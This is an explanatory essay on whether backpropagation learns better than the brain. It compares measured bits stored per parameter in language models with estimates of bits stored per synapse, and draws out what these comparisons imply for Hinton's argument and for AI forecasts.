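# Does backpropagation learn better than the brain? Knowledge per connection, data efficiency and what they imply for AI forecasts

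## The argument that backpropagation learns better than the brain

Backpropagation is the algorithm that trains almost every current AI system, including chatbots such as ChatGPT. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped establish the algorithm in the 1980s and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has argued since 2023 that it may learn better than the human brain does. His main evidence is that chatbots know more than a person does, with far fewer connections. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), he put the biggest chatbots at about a trillion connections and the human brain at about 100 trillion. Yet he said the chatbot "knows far more than you do", which suggests it has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". In later talks he has said that chatbots know thousands of times as much as any one person.

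If Hinton is right, machines already learn better than people and may only need to be made larger. But people learn from far less data. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the language that a model trains on, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the child has the worse learning algorithm.

### Neurons, parameters, tokens and bits

In an article for lay readers, Hinton described how a neuron in the brain collects signals from other neurons and sends spikes of electrical activity along a thin strand, the axon, which splits into thousands of branches. Each branch ends at a synapse, the junction where one neuron acts on the next. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change as a person learns. By the usual estimates, a human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections (Fortune, 2023).

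An artificial neural network imitates this arrangement with arithmetic. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number. A weight represents the strength of a synapse. Nearly all of a network's parameters, or adjustable numbers, are weights, and people who compare models with brains usually treat one parameter as equivalent to one synapse. The word "connection" refers to either.

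A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. It takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In training, a computer runs real text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text already contains the answer. A language model can therefore have trillions of training examples, as Hinton pointed out in Yascha Mounk's podcast conversation *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*.

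The usual unit for comparing what a model knows with what a person knows is the bit. One bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, and identifying a stranger's birthday takes about eight and a half. Bits also measure prediction error. If a model gives the true next token a probability of one in eight, its loss on that token is three bits. Its pretraining loss is the average loss per token on text it has not seen, so a lower loss means better prediction.

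### The problem of credit assignment

Adjusting the parameters is hard. When a network with a trillion connections gives a poor answer, the learning algorithm has to determine which connections to strengthen, which to weaken and by how much. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

Hinton explained backpropagation to Mounk using the example of a network that has to tell pictures of birds from other pictures. At first its weights are random, and it rates any picture as 50% likely to be a bird. One could make a single connection slightly stronger, run a few hundred pictures through the network, and keep the change if the answers improve overall. This resembles evolution by small mutations, and it would eventually work. But every connection needs its own experiment with hundreds of pictures, so the method is far too slow for a network of any useful size, even with today's computers.

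Backpropagation replaces all those experiments with one calculation. Suppose the network rates a picture of a bird at 55%. The algorithm takes the gap between that answer and the right one and works backward through the same connections, layer by layer, using calculus to find how a small change in each connection would affect the answer. It then changes all of them a little at once. The aim of one step is modest: 55.001% instead of 55%. Hinton's estimate is that with a billion connections this goes a billion times faster than testing them one at a time. (He does not claim the invention. Many people found the algorithm, he told Mounk, and what he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 was that it could learn interesting representations of words.)

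The backward calculation produces the gradient, which gives a direction of improvement for every connection. Hinton thinks the brain probably has something like a gradient, but no one knows how the brain gets it. A synapse has no obvious access to an error computed far away in the network. Many theories of learning in the brain therefore rely on local learning rules, which change a connection using only signals available at that connection. Hinton finds some theories of how the cortex could obtain gradients moderately plausible, but he thinks none works really well.

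### How Hinton changed his mind

For most of his career, Hinton assumed that the brain learned better than backpropagation. In an interview from the time of GPT-3, reposted on downes.ca, he noted that the model, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was about a thousand times smaller than the brain. He also noted that people have many parameters for the amount of data they get. Neural networks coped surprisingly well in that situation, he said, but "people are even better".

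Early in 2023 he came to doubt this. A TIME profile that year dated the realization to February, and in May he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In October he described how his view had changed in MIT CBMM's *CBMM10 Panel*, a discussion among AI researchers and neuroscientists. He had been thinking about analog computing as a way to save energy when it occurred to him that digital systems trained by backpropagation might be better than brains. "They can pack a lot more knowledge into a lot fewer weights", he told the panel. He now thought they were probably a better form of intelligence, one that could not have evolved because it uses so much energy. For 50 years he had expected AI to improve as it became more like the brain, but he told the panel, "I no longer really believe that".

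The figures in the argument have always been rough. In May 2023, according to Fortune, Hinton said that the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, knew "hundreds of times more" than any single human. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he said in a public lecture in Hobart in January 2026 that GPT-5 had about 1% of the brain's connections and thousands of times a person's knowledge. These multiples are impressions in round numbers, and the connection counts are also uncertain because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size when it released the model.

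Hinton's explanation has had two parts from early on. One is the learning algorithm, and the other is that copies of a digital model can learn from different data and pool the results. He has come to emphasize the second. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* (2025), he called such sharing "one reason" that chatbots know so much, and did not mention a better algorithm. When he retold his change of mind on a podcast in June 2026, he described the "thing that's much better than our brains" as the ability to copy and share (passage reproduced in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*). Someone who accepts Hinton's conclusion today may therefore do so for different reasons than those he stressed in 2023.

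### Mortal computation

Both parts of the explanation depend on a distinction between two kinds of hardware, which Hinton set out in the abstract of a lecture, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*. Engineers build digital computers so that every machine carries out the same instructions in the same way, which takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy. The same model can therefore run on any suitable machine. Hinton calls such a model immortal because its owner can load the stored weights onto another machine if the first is destroyed.

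The alternative is to compute with the physical quirks of a particular piece of hardware, as a brain does. Analog hardware can run on very little power, and no two copies need to be identical. But the connection strengths suit only the hardware that learned them. A person's synaptic strengths would be useless in another person's brain, and the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails, which is why Hinton calls this computation mortal. A younger system can acquire the knowledge only by imitating an older one's outputs, a process Hinton describes as slow and painful.

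The distinction also limits which learning algorithms are possible. Backpropagation needs an accurate description of what the network computes in order to work out how each connection affects the output. A digital system has such a description, but a mortal system has to learn without a good model of its own components. Hinton writes in his abstract that digital computation has a learning procedure that "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware", and he concludes that digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge than biological computation". The first statement does not establish the second, because it compares backpropagation only with procedures that researchers have devised. Nobody has identified the brain's own procedure, so the failures of those procedures do not show how well the brain learns.

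### The argument in five premises

Hinton usually gives the argument in two or three sentences. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Large language models hold more knowledge than any one person.
2. They have fewer connections than a human brain.
3. They therefore store more knowledge per connection.
4. The cause is that backpropagation is a better learning algorithm than the brain's.
5. A better algorithm, running on growing hardware, will overtake people.

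Testing the first premise requires measuring retained knowledge, the information in bits that a person or a model can be shown to hold. Psychologists can test how much people remember, and AI researchers can test how many facts a model reproduces. The premise is hardly in doubt for encyclopedic facts. It is less clearly true if we also count knowledge that people rarely write down, such as the faces they recognize, the layouts of the buildings they know and the feel of riding a bicycle.

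The evidence on connections comes from counts of synapses in samples of brain tissue and from parameter counts where companies publish them. The factor of 100 is probably reasonable as a rough figure for the models Hinton has in mind. It is harder to say whether one synapse is equivalent to one parameter. Hinton observed in an interview with Valence that many synapses serve other purposes, such as breathing, though he added that most synapses are in the neocortex.

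The third premise is that knowledge per connection equals retained knowledge divided by the number of connections. If a model knows a thousand times more than a person and has a hundredth of the connections, its knowledge per connection is 100,000 times higher. This ratio describes what a system has stored, which may be far less than its storage capacity. A working hard disk also has a low ratio when it is nearly empty.

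Most of the dispute concerns the fourth premise, because a high ratio can have causes other than the algorithm, such as the far greater amount of text the model has seen. To isolate the algorithm, researchers would have to train networks of the same size on the same data with different learning rules and compare the results. They can compare backpropagation with invented brain-like rules this way, but not with the brain's actual rule, for which they have only indirect evidence from recordings of living brains.

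The fifth premise is a forecast based on trends in computing, data and model performance. It combines a question of feasibility, whether AI built by known or discoverable methods can outpace people at all, with a question of timing, when it will if it can. Hinton told Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist who interviewed him for a podcast, that superintelligent AI would very likely take more than five years and might take as long as twenty. "Growing hardware" needn't mean more connections. TIME wrote in 2023 that models could reach 100 trillion connections in less than five years, but in January 2026 Hinton still put their number at about 1% of the brain's, even though models had improved a great deal in between.

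The conclusion could be true even if the fourth premise were false, because a worse algorithm with enough data, speed and copies might still overtake people. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of Hinton's, takes a comparable position on the dangers of AI. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, his reply to the CBS broadcast, he judged Hinton "wrong about some of the science, but right about what's at stake".

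### Three meanings of "efficient"

Much of the confusion about the fourth premise comes from the word "efficient", which can refer to computation, data or storage. An algorithm can do well on one and badly on another.

Computational efficiency refers to how much computation one update of the connections takes. By this measure, backpropagation is a billion times more efficient than the one-at-a-time method, and large language models would not exist without that gain. But the one-at-a-time method is blind trial and error, which few people would propose as a theory of the brain.

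Data efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and people appear to be well ahead of models on it. The data gap is how many times more data a model needs than a person to reach a comparable skill. Part of the gap may come from a difference in priors, meaning what a learner brings to a task before seeing any data from it. Hinton holds that a trained model is not nearly so far behind people on a new task.

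Storage efficiency is the number of bits per connection, and it is the only one of the three that Hinton's comparison of chatbots and brains bears on directly. Concluding from it that backpropagation is a better learning algorithm requires assuming that a good learner stores a lot in each connection. Hinton gave a reason to doubt this in his conversation with Mounk, where he said that the brain and backpropagation are "solving somewhat different problems". The biggest language models, he said, have about a trillion connections and trillions of training examples, so training has to fit a lot of knowledge into relatively few connections. A person lives for about two billion seconds and has 100 trillion connections, or some 50,000 for every second of life. The brain therefore has little need to store knowledge densely, and good reason to use more connections if that helps a person learn more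 from each experience.

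## How many bits a language model stores per parameter

Researchers can measure a language model's storage capacity directly by training it on invented facts and counting exactly how many bits those facts contain. In experiments so far, models stored about 2 bits per parameter for facts stated in ordinary sentences and about 3.6 for random strings. These experiments used small networks and artificial data, so the figures may not hold for the largest models.

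### Invented biographies

Real facts make poor test material. Nobody knows how many facts a model's training text contained, or how many bits each was worth, and benchmark scores do not convert into bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got around this by inventing people. For each person, a computer picked a name and then drew six attributes independently and at random:

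| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

Each person therefore accounts for about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. The name adds a few more bits, because a model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names are in the dataset.

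The computer then wrote the facts out in English, using 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffling the sentences, so the same person rarely appeared twice in the same words. Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks from scratch on only these biographies. Most of the networks were versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. Each dataset described between 10,000 and 10 million people.

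The step from a model's loss to stored bits is a subtraction. A model that knows nothing about a person can do no better than give each of the 200 birth cities a probability of 1 in 200, for a loss of 7.64 bits. If the trained model gives the right city a probability of one half, its loss is 1 bit, and the other 6.64 must have come from its parameters. If it is certain of the right city, it has stored all 7.64. Adding this up over everyone in the dataset and dividing by the number of parameters gives the capacity ratio:

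R = N × [(log₂ N₀ − L_name) + (log₂ S₀ − L_value)] / P

Here N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes and P the number of parameters. L_name is the model's average loss on a person's name, and L_value its average loss on that person's attributes, both in bits. The measure includes only tokens that carry a fact, so predicting the rest of a phrase such as "spent her early years in" adds nothing to it. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that, apart from small terms, any model with these losses needs at least this many bits in its weights, whatever its design.

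With enough training, the best models of every size reached 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. The newer LLaMA and Mistral designs did about as well as GPT-2, and so did networks without the feed-forward layers that many researchers regard as the main store of facts.

The models could use what they had stored to answer questions, not just recite it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained them further on questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?" for half of the people, then asked about the other half. Only the models right at the limit of their capacity lost some accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2.

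### Exposure, precision, sparsity and junk

Models stored 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 1 bit after 100 exposures. An exposure is one encounter with a fact in any wording, so a single pass through a large web crawl might expose a model to the capital of the United States a million times and to the founding year of a village school once. The 2-bit figure therefore applies to facts repeated often in the training text.

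The networks were trained with 16-bit numbers, and rounding every parameter to 8 bits afterward barely reduced their capacity. An 8-bit parameter can hold at most 8 bits, so these models were using about a quarter of the theoretical maximum. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. The 4-bit result comes from one software package applied after training, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that accounting for the lower precision during training might preserve more capacity.

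Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers are split into parallel blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a version with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8% of its parameters on any one token. Counting all its parameters, its capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary network's. The total parameter count is therefore the right one to use when comparing such a model's storage with a brain's.

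Junk data reduced capacity the most. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the training tokens described people from a pool of 100 million, so large that most of them appeared in training once or never. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Even with 1,000 exposures, capacity was 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no junk. Adding a special token to the start of every useful passage, similar to a web page's domain name, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. Highly repetitive junk did not reduce capacity. Developers filter their training text, but it still contains a mixture of useful and junk data, so a real model could easily store well under 2 bits of useful knowledge per parameter.

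### Random strings

A model that correctly completes a sentence may have memorized it or worked out the ending from general patterns. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question asking for 2 to the power of 100. A model that answers correctly could have seen the answer before or learned to multiply.

Morris and colleagues define memorization in terms of compression. A model contains information about a text if having the model lets someone encode the text in fewer bits. The number of bits needed to encode a token equals the model's loss on it, so the reduction can again be calculated from the loss. To separate memorization from generalization, they use a reference model that represents the general process behind the data. Any reduction that the reference model could also achieve counts as generalization, and any further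 reduction from the trained model counts as memorization of that dataset.

In the cleanest version of their experiment, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks on random strings, which have no patterns to generalize from. Each string has 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. Each network memorized small sets of strings completely. As the sets grew, the total number of bits it memorized rose and then leveled off at the network's capacity. One network with 6.86 million parameters leveled off at 25.1 million bits, or about 36,000 strings.

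The networks plateaued at between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra digits stored no information. Morris and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because training may not find the best possible weights.

The capacity figure comes from models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters. The paper also uses larger models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, to test a different prediction about whether an outsider can tell if a given passage was in the training data.

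The networks behaved differently on real web text once they had filled their capacity by memorizing individual passages. With still more data, they memorized less of each passage and became better at predicting text they had not seen. One explanation Morris and colleagues mention is that a network that can no longer store passages separately has to store what they have in common.

### Why the two figures differ

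The random strings are easier to store than the biographies. Their tokens always come in the same order, and every token counts as information. In the biographies, a fact appears in different wordings and positions, and the model has to link it to the right name. The model also uses some capacity to learn the English sentences, which the measure doesn't count.

Morris and colleagues also trained their networks for longer on each item. They used 2,048 strings per step for a million steps, so the 6.86-million-parameter network trained about 57,000 times on each string in a dataset just big enough to fill it. Longer training alone probably does not explain the gap, because Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) gave their networks up to 40,000 exposures to each fact and still got about 2 bits per parameter in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*

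Basareh and colleagues used random three-part facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France) and searched for the narrowest one-layer network that could get every fact right, tuning the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier studies had. Their main finding was that the width the network needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This is compatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter because the network also has an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every person, place or thing it can name. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, this table went from 25% of all parameters to 99%. Counting every parameter, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter at the six largest dataset sizes, with signs of leveling off. The networks were tiny, with about 330,000 parameters for the largest dataset, and the test was strict, because a single wrong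 answer counted as failure.

A capacity near 2 bits is also weaker evidence for backpropagation than it may seem. Morris and colleagues note that theoretical work going back to 1965 had already found that single-layer networks can store up to 2 bits per parameter. That limit applies however the weights are learned, because it concerns which settings of the weights exist. All of these experiments used backpropagation, so they don't compare it with other learning rules.

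### A trillion parameters and Wikipedia

A model with one trillion parameters, about the size Hinton had in mind, has a capacity of 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes, at 2 bits per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter its capacity is 450 gigabytes, and at the 1 bit that Allen-Zhu and Li found for less familiar facts it is 125 gigabytes.

English Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in February 2024. Allen-Zhu and Li put Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks together at 20.5 billion words and believe that these contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If the knowledge is spread evenly over the words, Wikipedia's share is about 3 billion bits, and the model could hold 650 times as much. The 14 billion figure is a judgment, but the model would have far more capacity than Wikipedia needs even if the figure were much too low. At ten bits per word, which is more than a good compression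 program needs to reproduce English prose exactly, Wikipedia comes to 45 billion bits, or little more than 2% of the model's capacity.

By the same arithmetic, a model with 7 billion parameters should have room for everything in Wikipedia and the textbooks. Real models of that size store far less of it, because most of those facts appear fewer than a thousand times in their training data and the models also have much else to learn.

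The calculation also extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest network in which Allen-Zhu and Li counted bits had half a billion parameters, so a trillion-parameter model is 2,000 times larger. It is at least 50,000 times larger than the networks trained on random strings. In the biography experiments, the number of bits per parameter held steady as network size varied several hundredfold, which is encouraging, but nobody has repeated them at the scale of a frontier model.

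### Inferring a model's size from what it knows

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides some evidence from large models by trying to infer their parameter counts from their knowledge of obscure facts. A model can work out the answer to a math problem, but it has to have stored a fact like the year a provincial museum opened, and storage takes parameters.

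Li, the chief scientist of Pine AI, assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Many of the harder ones are about founding dates from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or about little-known computer scientists. A question's tier depends on which of six models of increasing size answer it correctly. For example, a question belongs in the third tier if a model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 7.6 billion does not.

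In the version revised by July 2026, Li calibrated the test on 93 models whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size accounted for 91% of the variation between models (R² = 0.910). When Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48. Some errors were far larger. Li estimated 490 billion parameters for a model with 70 billion, and 18 billion for one with 109 billion.

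For closed models, the revised version estimates 4.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and 3.5 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with a range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. Very few of the calibration models have more than a trillion parameters, so even these wide ranges are probably too narrow. Refusing to answer also lowers a model's score, because a refusal scores no higher than a wrong answer. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is only 236 billion parameters, about a quarter of the estimate for Opus 4.5, and Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals.

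The first version, from April 2026, had put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found that the code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This inflated the scores of small models that guessed a lot. They also judged 131 questions to be ambiguous or wrong. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, with a range from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They presented the new estimate as a sign that the method was fragile, and said they remained quite uncertain about the model's real size. Li replied that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models", and later rewrote the scoring. GPT-5.5 has thus had three estimates in a few months, and the highest is more than six times the lowest.

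The broader patterns are more trustworthy than the individual estimates. Larger models know more obscure facts, and this holds across four orders of magnitude in size. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicts the score better than the number active on each token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), which fits the biography experiments. Sturb and LawrenceC caution that part of this difference arises because the active counts fall in a narrow range, and that the total count's advantage in prediction error is modest.

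Most relevant to Hinton's argument, Li found no clear sign among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 that newer ones store more knowledge of obscure facts than older ones of the same size. Sturb and LawrenceC tried several ways to overturn this result in the first version, and none worked. Over much the same period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month at a fixed size. Nearly three years of improvements in training therefore made models of a given size much better at reasoning without noticeably increasing how many facts they store.

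None of this confirms the 2-bit figure for frontier models, because Li's questions sample a model's knowledge and do not count its bits.

### Skills and patterns

A count of stored facts also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. The clearest example is looped models, which run the same layers several times, feeding the output back in, and so do more computation without more parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports a version of the biography experiment on networks of 1 million to 40 million parameters. The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they used one loop or four.

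On reasoning, however, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters did far better than a conventional model with 8 billion, despite having about a third of the room for facts. It scored 91% on MATH500, a set of competition-style math problems, while the conventional model scored 62%. The two had different training data, so looping may not explain the whole difference.

How quickly a model can retrieve facts is separate from how many it can store. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, trained looped models on biographies and tried to read out the answers after each loop. In models with eight loops, nearly all the information was readable about halfway through when the model had learned facts about 20,000 people, but not until 84% of the way through when it had learned facts about 100,000. The final amount of information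 per person was almost the same. When training rewarded a correct answer after every loop, the facts were available after the first.

Patterns among facts also complicate the count. If Anna is Ben's sibling, then Ben is Anna's, so a model that has learned this rule doesn't need to store both statements. Basareh and colleagues found that networks could be smaller when the facts had such symmetries, provided the training settings were well tuned. Real knowledge has many regularities, so a model may be able to answer many more questions than its capacity in bits would suggest.

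Grammar, arithmetic, programming and a sense of style also take up parameters. Li divides a model's parameters in principle into those for facts, procedures and language, but doesn't measure how many go to each. The trillion-parameter model's 2 trillion bits have to cover all three.

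## How many bits a synapse can store

Synapses in the rat hippocampus come in about 25 distinguishable sizes, which corresponds to between 4 and 5 bits each. This isn't directly comparable to the 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter that small language models stored in experiments, because the synapse figure is based on volumes measured under a microscope, whereas the model figure is the amount of information a network could reproduce. Theories of how much a network of synapses could recall give at most 2 bits per synapse, and often only a fraction of a bit.

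### Measuring precision with pairs of synapses

The number of bits a synapse can hold depends on how precisely the brain can set its strength. If the same experience sometimes left a synapse at strength 10 and sometimes at 20, the difference between 10 and 20 would carry no information. The ideal test would give two synapses exactly the same experience and compare their strengths afterward.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) found that brains already contain such pairs (*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*). An axon sometimes forms two synapses on the same dendrite, a branch where a neuron receives input. Both synapses get the same incoming spikes and sit on the same stretch of the receiving cell, so they share a history. If that history sets their strength, they should end up equally strong, and any difference shows how imprecise the process is.

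Strength is hard to measure in preserved tissue, so Bartol and colleagues measured size. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny bulbs that stick out from the dendrite, and the volume of a spine's head correlates closely with the strength of its synapse. They used images from three adult male rats of the hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. A block of tissue from one rat, measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometers, contained 287 complete spines and 10 usable pairs. The other two rats supplied 7 more pairs, bringing the total to 17.

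For each pair, Bartol and colleagues calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the two volumes divided by their mean. The median was 0.083, and it was about the same for small spines as for large ones. When one axon formed synapses on two different dendrites, the coefficient was 0.39, no lower than for spines chosen at random.

They then worked out how far apart two sizes must be for an observer to tell them apart despite this scatter. By a common standard, the observer has to be right 69% of the time, which requires each size to be about 17% larger than the one below it. The largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest, so the number of distinguishable sizes is the number of 17% steps in a 60-fold range:

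N = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

Twenty-six sizes can store 4.7 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 26. A stricter standard of 76% gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits. The result is fairly insensitive to such choices because halving the number of sizes removes only one bit.

Members of the same team improved the calculation in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). The original method assumed that sizes filled the whole range, including stretches where the sample had no spines, so its count depended heavily on the largest spine. Adding one very large spine from an older study would have raised the count to 39. The new method sorted 288 spine heads into bins as wide as the typical difference within a pair, and counted the bins that contained spines. This gave 24 sizes, with a standard error of 5.4, and the very large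 spine would have added only one. A synapse would hold 4.59 bits if all 24 sizes were equally common, but it holds 4.1 with the frequencies they observed.

The two results agree closely, but they aren't independent, because Samavat and colleagues reanalyzed the same block of tissue from one rat. They used only its 10 pairs, which had a median coefficient of variation of 0.12.

### Distinguishable sizes and usable memory

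Bartol and colleagues call their figure of 4.7 bits a lower bound on what a synapse can store. Measurement errors make pairs look less alike than they are, and a synapse might hold more information in its chemistry. But for a comparison with the facts a language model can reproduce, 4.7 bits is better treated as an upper bound on what synaptic strength contributes.

One reason is that synapses are unreliable. A spike arriving at a synapse often releases no signaling chemical. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse with a 10% chance of release needs about 1,300 spikes before its average response is as precise as its size, which takes about 22 minutes at one spike per second. A neuron can average over many synapses at once, but then it no longer gets 4.7 separate bits from each.

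Results from other tissue also give lower figures. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (Karbowski and Urban, 2023) uses published measurements from several mammals, including humans, and estimates that a spine's volume or surface area stores 2 to 3 bits, or 4 to 8 distinguishable states.

The most serious challenge comes from *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues, 2022), which mapped the connections among 334 neurons of a single type in the visual cortex of a mouse. It found 160 connections made of exactly two synapses, often on different branches. The synapses fell into two overlapping groups, small and large. The two synapses in a connection usually belonged to the same group, with a correlation of 0.64, but within a group their exact sizes were essentially uncorrelated.

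If only the part that two synapses share records their common history, each one stores at most one bit this way. Dorkenwald and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining variation is random drift, but they allow that it could reflect signals confined to one part of a neuron. Such local signals might explain why Bartol's pairs, which were only a few micrometers apart, matched so well. The two groups also disappeared when Dorkenwald and colleagues included synapses from other types of neurons, so one bit isn't a safe figure for the whole cortex.

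Synapses also form and disappear. Small spines can vanish within days, although large ones can last for months or years. This doesn't necessarily erase a memory. *Formation and Maintenance of Robust Long-Term Information Storage* models a group of synapses that keeps information its individual members would lose. But storing a memory across a group takes more synapses, which reduces the number of useful bits in each.

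### What a network can retrieve

Theorists instead work out how many patterns a network can learn and still recall correctly, then divide the total information by the number of connections.

The simplest case is a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. Elizabeth Gardner showed in the 1980s that a perceptron with N inputs can learn the right response, firing or staying silent, to at most about 2N random patterns. Each response is one bit, so the limit is 2 bits per connection, which Morris and colleagues also cite for single-layer artificial networks. *An attractor neural network architecture with an ultra high information capacity* (2015) notes that this limit holds even if the connections have unlimited precision. Measuring the connection strengths directly could then yield any number of bits, but the neuron's responses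 cannot convey more than 2 per connection.

A Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, stores much less per synapse. Every neuron connects to every other, a memory is a pattern of active and inactive neurons, and the network can recall the whole pattern from a fragment. With N neurons, it can store about 0.138N random patterns of N bits each in roughly N² connections, or about 0.14 bits per synapse. If each synapse has only two possible strengths, the capacity is still 0.10 bits per synapse, according to *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (2021). A brain that works like a Hopfield network would therefore gain little from having 26 sizes of synapse.

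Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, describe a model that Hopfield published in 2006, in which a network of 1,000 neurons remembers people, each described by 50 traits that amount to 216 bits. Its two-state synapses could physically hold just under a million bits, enough for about 4,500 people, but recall deteriorates at about 250 people because memories share synapses and interfere with each other.

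The gap between 0.14 and 2 bits shows that the learning rule can affect how much a synapse stores. The Hopfield rule is local and strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, whether or not the network can then recall the memory. The perceptron's rule corrects mistakes and can reach Gardner's limit, but it needs an error signal for each neuron, and nobody knows whether neurons in the cortex receive one. The gap lends some support to Hinton's idea that error correction packs more knowledge into each connection. However, the advantage shrinks when each memory involves only a small share of the neurons, as probably happens in the brain. With two-state synapses, a local rule then approaches the best possible capacity, although slowly.

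Brunel, Hakim and colleagues (2004) applied perceptron theory to the Purkinje cell, a neuron in the cerebellum. The theory's prediction of how synaptic strengths are distributed in a well-trained neuron agreed well with measurements. They concluded that one cell can learn up to 40,000 associations, or 5 kilobytes. A Purkinje cell has more than 100,000 of these synapses, so even when well trained it would store less than half a bit per synapse. Many theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that networks like Hopfield's can retrieve at most a fraction of a bit per synapse, according to *The storage capacity of Potts models for semantic memory retrieval*.

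All these limits assume that a network learns a fixed set of patterns and stops. A brain keeps learning, and new memories overwrite old ones. The problem is worst for synapses with few states, because a single change can erase what the synapse stored. The best remedy in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* is to let each new pattern change only a small, random fraction of the synapses. Even then, storage grows with the square root of the number of two-state synapses, so a hundred times as many synapses store only ten times as much. In models, memories last longer if each synapse has hidden internal states that change at different speeds. *How Dendrites Affect Online Recognition Memory* objects that such a synapse needs more than ten parameters of its own.

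### Information in the wiring

Learning can create and remove synapses as well as change their strength, so the pattern of which neurons connect can hold information too.

An axon passes close to many dendrites without forming a synapse on them. Stepanyants, Hof and Chklovskii (2002) estimated the number of these potential sites and the fraction that have a synapse, which was 0.26 in mouse neocortex, 0.18 in rat hippocampus and 0.12 to 0.23 in macaque visual cortex. If a quarter of the sites have synapses, recording whether any one site has a synapse takes about 0.8 bits. With four sites per synapse, the wiring could store a little over 3 bits per synapse. This figure rises as the fraction of sites with synapses falls, and Stepanyants and colleagues put the maximum at 3 to 5 bits.

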